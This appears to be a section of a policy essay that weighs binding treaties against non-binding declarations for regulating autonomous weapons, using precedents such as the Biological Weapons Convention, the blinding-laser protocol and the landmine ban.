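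The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the clearest case of a binding ban that failed to constrain one of its members. The convention had no inspectors to check compliance. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and was one of the three governments that kept its official text, but then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992, under Boris Yeltsin.

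Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, wrote that its scientists had assumed the Americans were cheating too. But President Nixon had unilaterally renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the armed forces had destroyed the US stockpile by 1973, two years before the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. The United States kept its unilateral pledge while the Soviet Union broke the treaty, probably because the Soviet government wanted the weapons more. Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal.

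Legal force did matter a little, but only after defectors exposed the Soviet programme and made it possible for Britain and the United States to accuse Moscow of violating a legal obligation.

The CCW's own 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a more encouraging precedent. Before such weapons had spread, the convention's parties adopted a protocol against using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The United States and China had been developing them, and a Chinese company had put one on sale that year. The United States, Russia and China later joined the protocol, and no army is known to have used such lasers on a large scale.

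It is less certain how much of this restraint the protocol caused. The Pentagon adopted its own policy against blinding lasers in September 1995, some weeks before the CCW's parties agreed on the text, and cancelled a portable laser weapon soon afterwards. It may have acted early because a ban was coming. The ban also required armies to give up little. They kept their lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and disabling sensors, and the protocol does not cover accidental blinding by these lasers.

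An autonomous drone is much more useful to an army than a laser that blinds soldiers. The wording of the 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers would also be hard to copy in a treaty on autonomous weapons, because a software change can turn a permitted drone into a prohibited one.

The 1997 landmine ban is better evidence that a treaty can make a state give up something it wants. Finland stayed out for years because it wanted mines to defend its long border with Russia. It joined in 2012 and then destroyed about a million of them. No declaration on military AI has led a state to give up anything comparable.

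Finland left the Mine Ban Treaty in January 2026, within two months of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. The treaty's legal force made leaving slower and more public. A state has to give reasons and six months' notice, and if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. The five governments had to defend the decision in their parliaments and wait, but none was persuaded to stay. Ukraine, which was already at war and could not leave, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. Other parties objected that the treaty does not allow this.

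The notice period is an advantage over a declaration, since neighbours learn of a change before it happens. No such rule applied when the United States stopped work on the US-led Political Declaration. But six months is short compared with the time it takes to clear a minefield. For software, the notice period may not matter at all, because a state could write the prohibited version during those months and install it the day after they end.

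### Are declarations quicker, more adaptable and easier to accept?

States have negotiated some treaties nearly as fast as the US-led declaration, which took nine months. Canada invited other governments to negotiate a landmine ban in October 1996, and they signed it fourteen months later. The ban on cluster munitions took 22 months. Willing states wrote both bans outside the CCW, so the CCW's consensus rule explains better than legal form why it has discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without starting to negotiate, a delay that supporters of declarations cite. The American proposal of November 2026 also suggests that a binding text need not take longer, since its non-binding text would have taken five years and Schialer's binding protocol two.

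Declarations are easier to update than treaties, but governments can use that flexibility to weaken them, as the United States did when it dropped the nuclear clause. Treaties can also adapt if their drafters plan for it. Twenty months after a former Russian spy was poisoned with a nerve agent in England in 2018, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added that family of agents to their list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise require human control in its main text and leave technical rules to an annex.

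The United States correctly objects that a treaty would create separate rules for the states that ratified it. But a declaration also divides the states that endorse it from those that don't, and the US-led text is worded too loosely to give even its supporters a common rule.

The argument that major powers will accept a declaration when they refuse a treaty is weaker now than it was in 2023. The United States, China and Russia have not endorsed the 2026 REAIM text, but all three are parties to the protocol on blinding lasers, a binding treaty. Whether these governments accept a text seems to depend more on how useful the weapon is than on whether the text is binding. Legal form still matters somewhat, since the United States told the CCW that it would work on a non-binding instrument but did not offer to work on a treaty.

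### Do declarations lead to law or take its place?

Non-binding declarations have sometimes prepared the way for treaties by settling their vocabulary and giving officials practice in working together. They have also let reluctant governments say that they had dealt with the problem.

| Non-binding text | What followed |
|---|---|
| UN declaration of principles on outer space, 1963 | Became the basis of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 |
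| Oslo declaration on cluster munitions, 2007 | Led to a treaty in 2008 |
| UN instrument on tracing illegal small arms, 2005 | Still non-binding, though many states had wanted a treaty |
| Declaration by 25 states on anti-vehicle mines, 2006 | No treaty, after the CCW had failed to agree on a protocol |
| CCW guiding principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | A mandate to draft an instrument of undecided status |

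The two texts that led to treaties had advantages the others lacked. Both superpowers supported the principles on outer space and had already agreed on most of the substance. The Oslo declaration was short, and its 46 supporting states committed to concluding a treaty by the end of the following year. The US-led Political Declaration contains no such goal, and the United States opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons.

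It is harder to prove that a declaration has replaced a treaty, because the treaty might have failed anyway. The talks on tracing small arms needed consensus, and the United States opposed a binding text. The choice may have been between a non-binding instrument and none, in which case accepting it did no harm. But once states had it, they had less reason to return to the question of a binding one, and more than twenty years later the rules are still voluntary.

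So far the declarations on military AI do not seem to have reduced the number of states that want binding rules. In the First Committee, 164 states voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 163 for the latest, although the first mainly requested a report and the latest called for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol in 2026. Austria, Belgium and Ireland had endorsed the US-led Political Declaration but evidently still wanted binding rules.

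Critics could answer that what matters is pressure on governments that refuse a treaty. A non-binding process gives those governments a respectable alternative to offer, and the United States used it this way in November. But US opposition to a treaty long predates the US declaration, so the declaration can hardly have caused it. The critics' worry is more plausible for uncommitted governments, which might have joined the campaign for a treaty if they had no easier way to show concern, though nobody seems to have counted how many there are.

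### Do declarations make the weapons respectable?

Critics say that a declaration asking armies to use AI "responsibly" implies that responsible use is possible and helps to normalize autonomous weapons. This criticism has some basis. The Seoul text of 2024 explicitly protects innovation, and the American working paper says that hampering "responsible innovation" in autonomy would be contrary to the CCW's humanitarian purposes.

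But treaties that regulate a weapon also legitimise the uses they leave open. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, adopted in 1980, forbids dropping them from aircraft on military targets in populated areas. Its rules are looser for those fired from the ground, and it excludes munitions that start fires only as a side effect, such as many that contain white phosphorus. Armies have used these gaps to defend attacks that burned civilians. A two-tier treaty on autonomous weapons would have a similar result, since anything in the second tier would be lawful if armies followed the rules.

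Only an outright ban avoids the problem. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems whose effects humans cannot adequately predict or control. A ban would settle what is unacceptable more firmly than any declaration has, but it would be harder to agree on. Meanwhile, armies have adopted drones without waiting for a declaration to legitimize them, and the fighting in Ukraine has probably done far more to spread drones than declarations about "responsible" use have.

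### A treaty without the major powers

Willing states could write a treaty without the United States and Russia. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it stays blocked. He thinks this will depend on what the 2027 and 2028 talks produce.

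States that want a treaty could call their own conference, as Canada did for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions, or take a text to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and within days the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China and Russia abstained, but China joined the treaty in 2020. The October vote suggests that a majority would support a text on autonomous weapons, though some of the 163 states in favour might not support a treaty with real prohibitions.

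The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions have had some effect on countries that never joined. The United States stayed out of the landmine ban but hardly used landmines for three decades. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, said in 2016 that it would stop producing them, citing falling orders and political difficulties with sales. The restraint was weaker when a war created a need for these weapons. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024, and Russia has used both throughout the war.

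A treaty on autonomous weapons would have less visible evidence behind it than the bans on landmines and cluster munitions had. Those weapons left casings and wounded children that campaigners could photograph, while the software that chose a target is hard for outsiders to inspect. Most of the main producers would not join. The states that have just left the landmine ban because of Russia would be unlikely to give up another weapon they could use to defend the same border. Similarly, none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since 2021.

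Such a treaty could still bind its members more tightly than a declaration does. Members could make it a crime for their companies to supply parts for autonomous weapons that target people, and could refuse to let allies operate such weapons from their territory. This would matter very little unless the treaty included countries with large arms industries, such as Germany or South Korea. Crisis channels and rules on encounters between rival drones would still require an understanding with the United States, Russia and China, whether binding or not.

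Whether any state starts treaty talks outside the CCW may depend on timing. After CCW review conferences disappointed supporters of a ban in 1996 and 2006, Canada and then Norway began separate processes within months. This time the conference gave supporters a two-year mandate that leaves open whether there will be a treaty. Many will probably stay with the Geneva talks until the end of 2028 to see the outcome, and armies will keep buying the weapons in the meantime.
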